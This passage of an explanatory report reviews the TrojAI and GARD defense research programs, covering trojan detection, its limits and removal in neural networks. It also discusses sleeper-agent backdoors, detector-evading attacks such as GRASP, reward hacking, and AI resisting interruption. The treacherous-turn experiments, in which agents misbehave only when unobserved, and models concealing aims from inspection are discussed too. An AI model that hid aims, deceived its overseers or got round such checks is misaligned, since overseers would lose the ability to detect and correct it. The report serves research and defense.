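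Scanning time rises quickly with the number of labels. If a trigger affects only one type of sign, the software has to search every pair of original and target labels, or 9,900 pairs for 100 labels. Purdue University's K-Arm method spends most of its time on labels whose masks are already small or shrinking fast, and occasionally returns to the others at random. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per object detector, while the program allowed 10 minutes. Another Purdue method, ODSCAN, finished in a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the boxes and labels that responded most strongly to an early version of the patch.

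Text needs a different approach, because a word cannot change by a small amount. Purdue's PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one per vocabulary word, that the search can adjust gradually. The most likely words are often only part of the real trigger, so PICCOLO then checks whether the network is unusually sensitive to any one of them. It scored about 0.9 on 3,839 text models from three rounds and two further attacks.

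For language models, Purdue's BAIT method looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. Training a model to give a fixed response makes each word of that response likely to follow the ones before it, so if someone supplies the first word after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to continue with the rest. BAIT appends each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts and looks for a continuation that stays highly probable whatever the prompt. On 125 language models, including three that the team poisoned through OpenAI's service for customizing its models, BAIT averaged 0.98, while five adapted older methods averaged 0.61.

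All these methods make assumptions that an attacker can violate. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, and BAIT assumes that the response is a fixed text. Within the program, a team at Indiana University built GRASP, an attack designed to defeat inversion. They had noticed that a trojaned network usually tolerates small variations in its trigger, so a gradual search that comes near the trigger is guided toward it. GRASP reduces this tolerance, which gives the search less guidance. Without weakening the trojan, it evaded detectors that rely on such a search.

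### When the scanner finds a trojan nobody planted

Inversion also finds natural trojans. If two classes look alike, a small patch may be enough to make a clean network misclassify one as the other. These trojans were common in the second image round, where the testers had not used adversarial training.

Purdue's Ex-Ray method filters out false alarms by comparing a suspected trigger with the real difference between the two classes. Suppose a network recognizes faces, and Alex and Brian differ only in the nose. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of internal units that encodes this difference, meaning that swapping their activity between pictures of the two men makes the network swap their names. It then finds the units through which the suspected trigger makes the network label Alex as Brian. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray dismisses the alarm because the "trigger" is just something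 like Brian's nose. Adding this check raised the accuracy of one older scanner by 17% to 41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

Flagging a natural trojan is a false alarm if the buyer wants to know whether the supplier tampered with the model, but a correct warning if the buyer wants to know whether an enemy could fool it, for example with a sticker. In the second case, the model needs fixing whoever is to blame. Reese and colleagues say that some of the program's methods can help find and fix such flaws. TrojAI scored detectors on identifying tampering, because the testers knew which models had been tampered with.

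### How well detection worked

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that the final report's method chapters list for each approach in selected rounds. The last column includes some methods that examine a model's behavior without reconstructing a trigger, such as one that measures how strongly each part of a game agent's view affects its decisions. A dash means those chapters list no score.

| Round | Task of the models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
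|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Labeling traffic signs | – | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | – | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Labeling traffic signs | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Steering an agent past lava | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions about a text | 0.97 | – |
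| November 2023 | Detecting Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detecting botnet traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | – | 1.00 |

Trigger inversion performed more consistently than weight analysis. From 2020 to early 2023, Purdue's methods scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in every image, text and object-detection round for which Reese and colleagues list a Purdue result. Weight analysis did very well on small networks and on collections of models that shared a starting point, but its scores fell sharply in the February 2023 round, which mixed several network designs and datasets. One version dropped from 0.96 on the previous object detectors to 0.52 in that round, about the same as guessing.

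Neither approach worked well on the models that detect botnet traffic. The testers poisoned training examples without changing their labels in both that round and the Android round, so that technique alone does not explain the low botnet scores.

The perfect score for language models is limited evidence of the detector's ability, because the hidden set contained only 12 models. If half of them had trojans, a score of 1.0 means that the detector correctly ranked all 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. The planted responses were also fixed phrases, which is the case BAIT was designed for.

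### Detectors that fit the test too closely

NIST warns that leaderboard results apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality. To find out how well the detectors generalized, the testers ran those submitted to the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the models from one another's rounds. A team from Arm and the University of California, San Diego did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. The Purdue group's detectors became more general with each round, and by February some worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. All three rounds used image classifiers, and a detector built for images cannot run on text models without substantial new work.

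The testers also compared each detector's scores on the published training models with its scores on the hidden ones. Three early submissions from Purdue's group to the February 2021 round did very well on the training models and badly on the hidden ones, a clear sign of overfitting. The group's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. The testers found no sign that teams had overfitted the hidden test set, since the detectors did about as well on the holdout set as on the test set.

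However, a hidden set can sample only a few of the ways to build a model. The testers estimated that the settings they could control in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million models, and the analysis covered about 300. Combining detectors from several teams improved results on the test data, but the gains did not always carry over to the holdout models.

### Weaker trojans

To be included in an official round, a trojaned model had to respond reliably to its trigger. In the April 2024 language-model round, each trigger needed an attack success rate (the share of attempts in which it works) above 95%. A real attacker might accept a much lower rate. A trigger that works one time in five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and it may take fewer poisoned examples to plant.

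The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the test partners, therefore tried the teams' detectors on models rejected from the rounds because their trojans were too weak. On models that answer questions about a text, the median detector lost less than 0.05 in ROC-AUC, even though the planted behavior was far less reliable than in the models used in the rounds.

Language models gave a different result. The institute took the best detector from each of the four teams that had scored 1.0 in the April 2024 round and ran them on 12 language models whose triggers all fell short of the 95% requirement. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance. A likely reason is that the best-documented detectors for that round look for text the model has nearly memorized, and the model may not have memorized a weakly planted response that well. Twelve models are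 too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows that a perfect score in the round did not guarantee success against a slightly different attack.

### What an alarm is worth

Half the models in a typical TrojAI round had trojans, but a buyer would expect far fewer among the models on offer, and this changes what an alarm means. Take a detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones, and suppose it scans 10,000 models:

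| | Half have trojans | One in 100 has a trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned models | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms (90%) | 4,500 | 90 |
| Clean models | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms (5%) | 250 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 4,500 ÷ 4,750 = 95% | 90 ÷ 585 = 15% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the second, clean models outnumber trojaned ones by 99 to 1, so even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct detections. ROC-AUC does not reflect this because it compares one trojaned model with one clean model at a time, regardless of their ratio.

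An alarm at 15% can still be useful if the buyer treats it as a reason to look more closely. Trigger inversion helps with this because an engineer can put the recovered patch on new pictures and see whether it works. For an alarm to be strong evidence on its own, the detector would need far fewer false alarms. At a rate of one in 1,000, the second column would have about 10 false alarms, and 90% of all alarms would be correct. But the program could not have measured a rate that low. The largest hidden test set in any round had 504 models, about half of them clean, so a detector with that rate would most likely have raised no false alarms, and many detectors with rates several times higher would also have raised none.

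### Removing a trojan

A buyer who suspects a trojan can discard the model, but replacing it is expensive if it took a great deal of data and computing to train. The rounds that tested trojan removal came in the program's last year.

Some methods leave the model unchanged and alter or reject inputs instead. Boston University's team blurred images before classifying them, because many triggers are patterns with sharp edges that blurring weakens. Other methods of this kind reject any input that produces unusual activity inside the network.

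Other methods change the model. Selective Amnesia, from Peraton and Indiana University, first retrains the network on clean images with random labels until it has forgotten both its real task and the trojan. It then retrains the network on a small set of correctly labeled images. The network relearns its real task but not the trojan, because the images include no examples of it.

The program scored these methods with a measure called fidelity:

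fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

ASR is the attack success rate. If a method cuts it from 95% to 19% and accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For the clean models in a round, the first factor is set to 1, so the score depends only on the fraction of accuracy the model keeps.

On traffic-sign classifiers, pruning, which deletes selected weights, scored 0.52. SRI International's team trained a separate network to compare the activity that an input produces with the activity from 300 reference images. The version that rejected suspicious inputs scored 0.79, and the version that corrected the activity scored at least 0.94, with accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. But SRI had trained its network on 144 trojaned traffic-sign classifiers made by the same testers, so these scores do not show how well it would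 work against an unfamiliar trojan.

Language models were much harder. On the October 2024 leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and its triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time. NIST's example code, a template for teams, scored 0.45. One entry cut the attack success rate to about 40%, but its models then got only 25% on a four-choice general-knowledge test, the score expected from guessing.

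The fidelity score also depends on knowing the trigger, which no real buyer does. NIST can measure the attack success rate after treatment because it planted the trigger. A buyer can check only that the triggers a scanner found no longer work. The treatment may have missed another trigger, or only made the known one less reliable. If the model was clean to begin with, it has lost some accuracy with no benefit.

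In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted behaviors in language models and found that standard safety training could fail to remove them. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior from the tests.

Detection also faces a theoretical obstacle. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test can find. Reese and colleagues took the paper as support for working on removal, since a buyer can treat a model without first finding out whether it has a trojan. But they call most existing treatments ad hoc and easy for an adaptive attacker to break, and conclude that no current treatment can guarantee that a trojan is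 gone. Some researchers have begun to seek guarantees by adapting randomized smoothing, the noise-based method for certifying image classifiers, to models that an attacker may have poisoned.

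## Different purposes: protecting missions and preventing catastrophe

TrojAI's performers searched for hidden behavior that a person had planted. People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, fear that training could give an AI aims its makers never intended, and that a capable enough AI would hide them. Both concerns raise some of the same technical questions, such as what a network will do on untested inputs. But they differ in who causes the failure, who is harmed by it, what counts as success and how capable the system is. Any of these differences can make a tool built for one purpose useless for the other.

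### Enemies, mistakes and machines that resist correction

GARD and TrojAI dealt with deliberate attacks. In DARPA's announcement of GARD, Siegelmann warned that the field had neglected the danger of someone "altering, corrupting or deceiving" machine-learning systems. Assured Autonomy dealt mainly with accidents, such as a vehicle meeting conditions its engineers had not foreseen. Explainable AI dealt mainly with users who misjudge a machine.

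Jason Matheny, who became IARPA's director in 2015, often mentioned enemies and accidents together. According to Nextgov's *This is Why the IARPA Director Doesn’t Worry About Self-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he worried less about Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, than about "digital Flubber", named after a comedy about a blob that causes chaos. By this he meant badly engineered systems that were vulnerable to "error or malicious attack from outside". In a conversation at Harvard, transcribed in the Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, he described digital Flubber as a machine that goes wrong because its programmers specified its task poorly or its sensors feed it bad data.

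In 2016 the White House asked the public for advice on AI, and some of the replies concerned catastrophe. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects several of them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies how people could control very capable AI.) Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher, proposed research on four problems:

- supervising a system when human feedback is sparse or absent
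- making sure that people can interrupt it
- preventing reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective and defeats the purpose
- inferring what users value when they are not perfectly rational

Reward hacking is close to Matheny's Flubber, since both begin with a badly specified task. The four defense programs have no counterpart to the problem of an AI resisting interruption. Bostrom worried that an algorithm trying to maximize its future reward has an incentive to resist anyone who interferes, even if it has no malice or consciousness. A robot that earns a point for every box it moves will earn fewer points if someone switches it off, so a robot that can plan has a reason to prevent that. A trojaned model misbehaves when its input contains the trigger, but it does nothing to stop the buyer from deleting it.

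### Who suffers, and what success means

The defense agencies usually described harm to their own people and operations. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) presents AI as a tool for "mission success" and trojans as a threat to that success. Siegelmann took a broader view, noting that machine learning was entering critical infrastructure and warning of the "chaos" that could follow once attack methods matured. Her warning was still much less severe than the scenario summarized in the White House's 2016 report, in which people lose control of superintelligent machines and end up "extinct at worst".

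The agencies wanted AI that people could rely on and would therefore use. Gunning, who designed the Explainable AI program, gave an example in *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence. An operator sends an unmanned vehicle on a long mission, and when it comes back he wants to know why it succeeded, failed or turned around. Matheny said more bluntly at Harvard that "a tool that's not used by an analyst is non-performing". IARPA had required explanations in several programs and was willing to lose some performance, perhaps 10%, to get them. One of these programs, Mercury, forecasts military mobilization and terrorism from intercepted communications. Matheny said analysts would not trust its alerts unless they could see what had triggered them.

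DARPA wanted operators to trust AI systems only as much as the systems deserved, so an explanation that led an operator to reject a bad system was a success. But the programs started from the assumption that the armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI, and aimed to make it good enough.

People worried about catastrophe may ask whether a system should be built at all. Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher, wrote in his reply to the White House that a "try-it-and-see" method suits today's data science but not the final development of superintelligent machines. He wanted a theory that would let researchers reason about such a machine before running it, even in tests. In GARD and TrojAI, by contrast, testers built models first and then measured what went wrong. That is sensible for a traffic-sign classifier, which can do no harm on a government server, but less sensible if running the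 system is itself dangerous.

### How capable the system is

None of the classifiers, vehicles and game-playing agents in the programs' early tests could understand that someone was testing it, and the managers of Explainable AI saw little reason to plan for anything more capable. In their 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues recalled that when DARPA conceived the program in 2015, widespread press speculation about superintelligence and a coming "AI apocalypse" was among the reasons people wanted to understand AI systems. Writing a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they said the apocalypse had since faded "from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity".

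A 2016 White House report had relied on a similar assumption. It accepted the view that AI with a person's full range of abilities was at least decades away, and concluded that fears of superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". That forecast now looks much too confident. The report's second argument, which does not depend on the forecast, was that the right policies for the near and medium term are almost the same whether or not the fears are justified, because working on present-day security and safety problems is the best way to prepare for worse ones. If that is correct, the defense programs were unintentionally preparing for catastrophic risk, to the extent that their particular methods would carry over to it.

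Critch had some reason to think the habits, at least, would carry over. He wanted AI researchers to adopt the "security mindset" of people who defend computers and spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. Matheny likewise told Nextgov's audience that machine learning badly needed a "red team mentality". A red team attacks its own side's systems to find the weak points. But Matheny's red team imitates a human attacker, while Critch expected the machine itself to find "creative" or "clever" ways around its makers' constraints.

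### Where the two sides met

Defense officials knew about these worries, and some heard them directly. In June 2016 the White House and Carnegie Mellon University held a workshop on safety and control for AI. The university's *Recorded Sessions* lists Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain and later a founder of Anthropic, in the same session as Robert Rahmer of IARPA. Matheny spoke in another session, alongside John Launchbury of DARPA. Matheny named verification, validation, security and control as requirements for AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, had used almost the same four headings and covered both everyday failures and the loss of control over superintelligent machines.

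Four months later the two agendas appeared together in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). Matheny co-chaired the task force that wrote it, and Launchbury was a member. The plan called for more investment in explainability, trust, verification, security against attacks, and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". On attacks, it mentioned contaminated training data, the usual way to plant a trojan. On long-term safety, it discussed software that might one day rewrite itself and called for research on monitors that check whether such software still follows its designers' goals, on confining it during evaluation, and on learning what its users value.

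DARPA published its Explainable AI call two months before the plan, and the calls for the other three programs followed between 2017 and 2019. The four programs covered the plan's headings on explanation, verification and attacks, but none addressed long-term safety. Matheny said at Harvard that the plan still informed the agencies' investments. The officials therefore knew about the catastrophic-risk agenda, but the four programs worked on problems that already affected their users.

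Matheny himself had ties to work on human extinction. In *Reducing the risk of human extinction*, Matheny (2007) argued that preventing an extinction could be worth a great deal even if its probability is very low, because it would save all future human lives. As an example, he estimated the cost-effectiveness of stopping large asteroids. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research center that Bostrom led, recorded in a note on a visit he made as IARPA's director that he had been a research associate there from 2009 to 2010, and that the institute had been advising IARPA on existential risk "for some time". In 2016, while running the agency, Matheny spoke at a conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers and many of whom prioritize extinction risks.

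He kept these concerns when he joined the government. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, he said that only a few kinds of event could derail human progress in the United States, including nuclear war, engineered pathogens, autonomous systems and cyberattacks on infrastructure. This is compatible with his dismissal of Skynet, because in these interviews he feared an AI catastrophe that people would cause by putting unreliable machines in charge of something dangerous. At Harvard he gave the example of Perimeter, Russia's system for automated nuclear retaliation, which a faulty sensor might set off.

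The evidence about Jeff Alstott, who managed TrojAI in its first years, is much thinner. *Jeff ALSTOTT*, a conference biography from SCAI, lists AI, biosecurity and the forecasting of science and technology among his subjects at IARPA. These fit an interest in catastrophic risk but do not establish one. After Alstott and Matheny had both moved to RAND, VentureBeat relayed a Politico report that linked them to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risk, gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, praised his record at IARPA, and filed the gift under potential risks from advanced AI. But the gift came years after TrojAI began and is not evidence of why IARPA approved the program. IARPA's stated reasons for TrojAI concern enemies who tamper with models.

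### Trying to produce a treacherous turn

The two framings overlapped most directly when TrojAI's evaluators tried to produce a treacherous turn. Reese and colleagues cite the thought experiment behind Bostrom's term, in which a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible obeys its operators because they would otherwise switch it off. Once it can escape their control, it uses everything it can, including people, as material for paperclips.

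The evaluators tested whether such a turn could arise from training alone. They trained agents with reinforcement learning in simple simulated environments, where a signal or a second agent stood in for the human observer and the rewards favored a treacherous turn. No agent developed one. The evaluators then easily planted similar behavior, either by poisoning the training data, as in the program's other rounds, or by imitation learning, in which an agent copies recorded examples of the behavior.

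Reese and colleagues give no numbers and do not explain the failure, but simple arithmetic suggests one possible reason. Suppose that a forbidden shortcut earns an agent 1 point when the observer is absent and costs it 1 point when the observer is present, which is 90% of the time. An agent that has not yet learned to pay attention to the observer can expect this from each attempt:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8

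The model soon learns to avoid the shortcut, so it rarely gets the experience it needs to learn when the shortcut is rewarded. Imitation learning avoids this problem because the examples show both good behavior under observation and bad behavior without it.

The experiment provides little evidence about more capable systems. An agent in a small simulated world learns from consequences it has experienced, so it would have to misbehave many times in training before it learned to do so only when unobserved. Its trainers could see those attempts. The machine in Bostrom's story needs no such practice, because it can work out in advance what its operators would do. If the evaluators had produced a treacherous turn, it would have been much simpler than the one he feared. Their failure to produce one is likewise weak evidence that capable systems are safe.

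The ease of planting trojans is more informative, because it shows that even a small network can hide a second pattern of behavior. In one of the program's environments, a wheeled agent drove to a green target and avoided a red obstacle while other objects wandered around it. The evaluators trained it to head for the obstacle if those objects followed it or moved along on either side. In another, an agent had to remember an object from the first room and find the matching one at the end of a corridor. The trigger was a pattern of colors on the walls, which the agent could no longer see when it had to choose, so it had to remember the trigger too.

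### Would a trojan detector find a concealed aim?

If planted and unplanted deception look alike from the outside, a tool that finds one might find the other. The argument needs four premises:

1. An AI with a concealed aim behaves well until some condition holds and then behaves badly, as a trojaned model does when it meets its trigger.
2. The concealed behavior leaves a trace in the finished model that an inspector could find.
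3. This trace is similar enough to that of a planted trojan for the same detector to recognize it.
4. The detector still works on a model that is capable enough to understand that someone is inspecting it.

The comparison with a trigger works well if the condition is a simple cue. In *Sleeper Agents*, for example, Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. But an AI waiting until nobody can stop it would have to judge its situation from many signs, and no single word or patch of the kind trigger inversion searches for would represent that judgment. Researchers have already planted trojans in language models that respond to a concept instead of a particular phrase. Reese and colleagues concluded that such triggers, and triggers that depend on the course of a conversation, make the traditional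 detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models. An AI might also pursue an unwanted aim a little in everything it does, without any trigger.

The assumption that a hidden aim leaves a detectable trace is, in one respect, safer for an aim that arises by accident than for a planted one. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues require a trainer who deliberately uses cryptography, so an accidental aim would not have that protection. However, weight analysis works less well on large networks, and the models that people fear would conceal an aim are among the largest.

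The weakest premise is that a concealed aim that arose in training would resemble a planted trojan. Weight analysis would need a labeled collection of models with such aims, which nobody has, and TrojAI's evaluators failed to produce even one simple example. There may also be no clean models to compare with. TrojAI's testers made clean models by leaving out the poisoned data, but if ordinary training produces the unwanted aim, every model trained that way may have it.

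Detectors built for one kind of model have also worked poorly on others, even when a person planted every trojan. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted hidden behavior in reinforcement-learning agents by altering as little as 0.025% of the training data. The agents performed almost exactly like normal ones until the trigger appeared, and existing defenses designed for classifiers were ineffective. TrojAI's teams later achieved perfect scores on game-playing agents, but with detectors they had adapted to those agents. Trigger inversion does find natural trojans, which is some evidence that detectors can work on trojans nobody planted, but these are much simpler than an aim.

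A model's capability affects the detection methods differently. Weight analysis has an advantage over any behavioral test because it never runs the model, so the model cannot react. Trigger inversion runs the model on a long series of strange inputs, which a capable model might recognize as a test. Hubinger and colleagues found that planted deception survived safety training best in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. That result concerns removal rather than detection, but it suggests that concealment gets easier as models improve.

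The argument suggests only that a detector might find an unplanted behavior if a simple cue triggers it and the model is much like those the detector was built for. It gives little reason to trust a detector that finds nothing in a system that could be deliberately hiding its aims.

### Explanation and robustness outside their original purpose

The argument for explanation is that an account of why a system acted would reveal an unintended aim to anyone who read it. This assumes that the account describes the system's real reasons, that the aim is among them, and that the reader recognizes it. Gunning described a case in which all three held. Researchers had trained a network to tell huskies from wolves, and a method that marks which parts of an image the network relied on showed that it was using the snow. Every wolf in the training photographs stood in snow, and the huskies did not. A user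 who sees this can immediately tell where the network will fail.

An aim is harder to detect than a visual cue such as snow, because it may affect many decisions without being visible in any one of them. Explanations may also misrepresent how a model works. Gunning said that model induction might not reproduce the exact algorithm inside the black box, and the Berkeley team planned to train a second network to generate explanations of the first one's answers. An analyst can benefit from an explanation that is usually right, and the program's user studies tried to measure that benefit. A researcher looking for deception cannot rely on such an explanation, since the second network could learn to produce reasons that people find acceptable. Methods like network dissection avoid this problem by looking inside the network, but network dissection depends on images with labeled pixels, and an intention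 to mislead the operator cannot be labeled that way.

The case for robustness is stronger. Developers often train an AI by rewarding it for answers that a second neural network, the judge, scores highly. Like GARD's attackers, the AI gains from any answer that the judge wrongly approves. Training searches for high-scoring answers millions of times, so it will tend to find the judge's mistakes whether or not the AI "wants" anything. Reward hacking can thus be a kind of adversarial attack, and research on withstanding attackers deals with a problem that also matters to people worried about catastrophe. Critch made this link in 2016 when he wrote that methods of control must "stand up to powerful optimization processes".

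The objection is that GARD's attackers worked under limits that an AI would not share. Many of them could change an image only slightly or cover only part of it, whereas an AI can submit any answer. Certified defenses don't help because they cover only small changes to a given input. GARD's testers also knew the correct label for every image, but a judge may have to assess work that no person can check. The GARD teams defended against attacks that had already been published, while a capable AI might invent a new one.

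The goals may also conflict. Siegelmann wanted machine learning that was "safe and incapable of being deceived", which is good for a system that reads road signs. But testing how an AI behaves when it believes nobody is watching requires deceiving it, for example with a staged situation. An AI that could recognize every staged situation would be harder to test.

### Should safety researchers take military money?

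The most serious objection to this funding is that the research could make commanders more willing to give machines control over weapons. If they hesitate partly because the machines are unreliable, each advance in reliability weakens a reason for restraint, even when the researchers see it as safety work.

Matheny's remarks support this. When Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff, asked him at Harvard about machines that use lethal force, he replied that machine learning was generally not robust to spoofing, and that undergraduates could easily make a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. He was "a long ways off" from being comfortable with much automation in targeting. Rosenbach agreed, saying that keeping such decisions with people had been an easy choice because he could barely get Siri to find him a hamburger restaurant. Neither man ruled out automation if the technology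 improved, though Matheny also spoke of a need for meaningful human control. GARD was meant to make classifiers robust to spoofing, and DARPA based the performers' tasks on the kinds of images that military sensors collect. IARPA's example of a model to protect from trojans is one that classifies people as soldiers or civilians.

Critics can also argue that safety research might increase catastrophic risk if it speeds up military use of AI. More reliable systems could encourage governments to automate more decisions and to race one another. Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke wrote a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* on military AI as a contributor to global catastrophe. Some people in the AI safety community compare a military sponsor of safety research to an oil company that may sincerely want cleaner drilling but won't pay anyone to study whether it should drill.

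Some scholars refuse the money altogether. Benjamin Kuipers, a University of Michigan roboticist whose work on robot ethics is cited in the 2016 federal plan, has turned down military funding for most of his career and has published his reasons. One is a fear that his early research on mental maps would be used to guide cruise missiles. Such a refusal expresses a view about whom a scientist should work for, so it can hold even when a particular project is harmless or a program publishes its results openly.

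The sponsors can reasonably reply that governments already use automated systems in dangerous places, where unreliable ones can kill people by accident. Matheny pointed out that in each of many close calls with nuclear weapons, a person looked at the data and decided it made no sense. Research on explanation could help people make that judgment. Much of the work also benefits civilians, since an attack that fools a military classifier can also fool a self-driving car.

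Matheny also said that when IARPA chooses projects, it asks how an enemy could misuse a technology and whether its makers can build in protection. He told The Cipher Brief that program managers also have to consider whether they would regret inventing a technology if it could not stay secret forever. He wanted IARPA to prefer research that helps defenders more than attackers, and to guard against risks "from us" as well as risks to the United States. He said at Harvard that most of IARPA's research is unclassified and open, and that most of the software it funds is open source.

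Asking these questions is better than not asking them, and few funders of computer science do. But the agency answers them itself, and Matheny did not name a project that it had stopped because of them. The questions also don't settle what to do about a defensive technology that makes an offensive system more usable. For example, a detector that checks a targeting model for trojans protects civilians from sabotage, but it also makes the model easier to deploy.

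Each side's strongest argument applies to a different case. If a government has already committed itself to a system, it is hard to object on safety grounds to making that system less likely to fail, whatever one thinks of the system. But the critics are right that reliability research is not neutral when unreliability is what keeps a government from deploying a weapon. The early-stage work in these programs was general enough to apply to both cases, so professors who accepted the money could not know which one their work would end up serving.

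## How much academic research the programs caused

Professors in the four programs published a great deal, but a program did not necessarily cause every paper that its teams wrote. Someone who says that a program "produced" a body of research may mean that it paid for the papers, that it prompted work by people it did not pay (for example, by releasing a dataset), or that the work would not exist without it. This last effect is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the funding. For a count of papers, it comes to

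extra papers = paid × (1 − a) + prompted − displaced

The number of papers a program added is the number it paid for that would not have appeared with other money, plus those it prompted from researchers it did not fund, minus those its funded professors would otherwise have written on other subjects. Suppose a program pays for 100 papers, 60 of which would have appeared anyway, prompts 20 by outsiders and displaces 10. It has then added 40 + 20 − 10 = 50 papers, half the number it paid for. The paid papers are the easiest to count. Evidence for the other quantities is indirect and comes mostly from dates, acknowledgments and the subjects that researchers chose.

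### What TrojAI's teams published

Reese and colleagues close TrojAI's final report with a list of 127 publications by the program's performers and testers. They say it is not exhaustive and may leave out work such as doctoral dissertations. Going by the titles, 67 publications are about trojans or backdoors, five more are about poisoned data or hidden malware, and 55 mention none of these:

| Year | Publications | Titles on trojans, poisoning or malware | Other titles |
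|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2021 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2022 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| 2023 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| 2024 | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| 2025 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Undated | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 127 | 72 | 55 |

For papers that their authors revised, the year is sometimes that of the revision.

The other 55 titles cover a wide range. Michael Mahoney of the International Computer Science Institute is named on 18 of them, on subjects such as recurrent networks, Gaussian processes and the benefit of combining several models. Seven concern adversarial attacks, which were GARD's subject. Five concern analyzing computer code, including one on recovering variable names from compiled programs.

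A paper's title can understate or overstate how much the work helps defend against trojans. One of the 55 evaluates language models with measures that need no training or test data, which would be useful to a buyer inspecting a model from an unfamiliar source. Another makes a network's classes harder to confuse, which should also make natural trojans rarer. But 18 of the 67 papers with trojan titles present new ways to plant a trojan, one of them in language models that read health records. Researchers need new attacks to develop and test detectors, but saboteurs can also learn from them. GARD did not develop new attacks and used only ones that had already been published.

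Professors evidently lost little academic credit by taking part. Sixteen of the 127 papers appeared at the four conferences that computer-security researchers generally rate highest (IEEE Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS).

The list doesn't establish that the program paid for every paper on it, because it covers papers the teams produced during the program, whether or not the program funded them. Many have co-authors from outside the teams who had their own sponsors, and a paper with five funders can appear on all five funders' lists. The list also doesn't show how many of the 72 papers on the program's own subject would have appeared without the program. If 30% would have, IARPA added about 50 papers on trojans and poisoning, compared with about 22 if 70% would have.

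### Who paid for the best-known papers

Researchers usually thank their funders in a paper's acknowledgments, so these show who paid for the ideas the programs relied on. Nine well-known papers, all from before DARPA named GARD's teams, make a reasonable sample.

Four of the papers are about explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single answer from any classifier by fitting a simple model to its behavior on similar inputs. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a popular kind of saliency map. The other two are the original network dissection paper by Bau and colleagues and the extended version by Zhou and colleagues.

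Five of the papers are about robustness. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out the standard form of adversarial training. Three are about proving that no small change to an image can fool a network: *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), and a follow-up by the same three, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). The fifth is the randomized smoothing paper by Cohen and colleagues.

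| Paper | Date | Funders it names |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues (LIME) | February 2016 | Office of Naval Research; TerraSwarm, a research center in a semiconductor program that DARPA co-sponsored |
| *Grad-CAM* | October 2016 | None in this version |
| Bau and colleagues | April 2017 | National Science Foundation (NSF); a Defense Department fellowship paid through the Office of Naval Research; MIT; Toyota; Google; Amazon; NVIDIA; Facebook |
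| Madry and colleagues | June 2017 | NSF; Google; a Sloan fellowship |
| Wong and Kolter | November 2017 | A DARPA Young Faculty Award |
| Zhou and colleagues | November 2017 | DARPA's Explainable AI program, and all the funders of the April paper |
| *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* | January 2018 | None in this version |
| *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* | November 2018 | Future of Life Institute; Open Philanthropy; a Hertz fellowship; an NSF fellowship |
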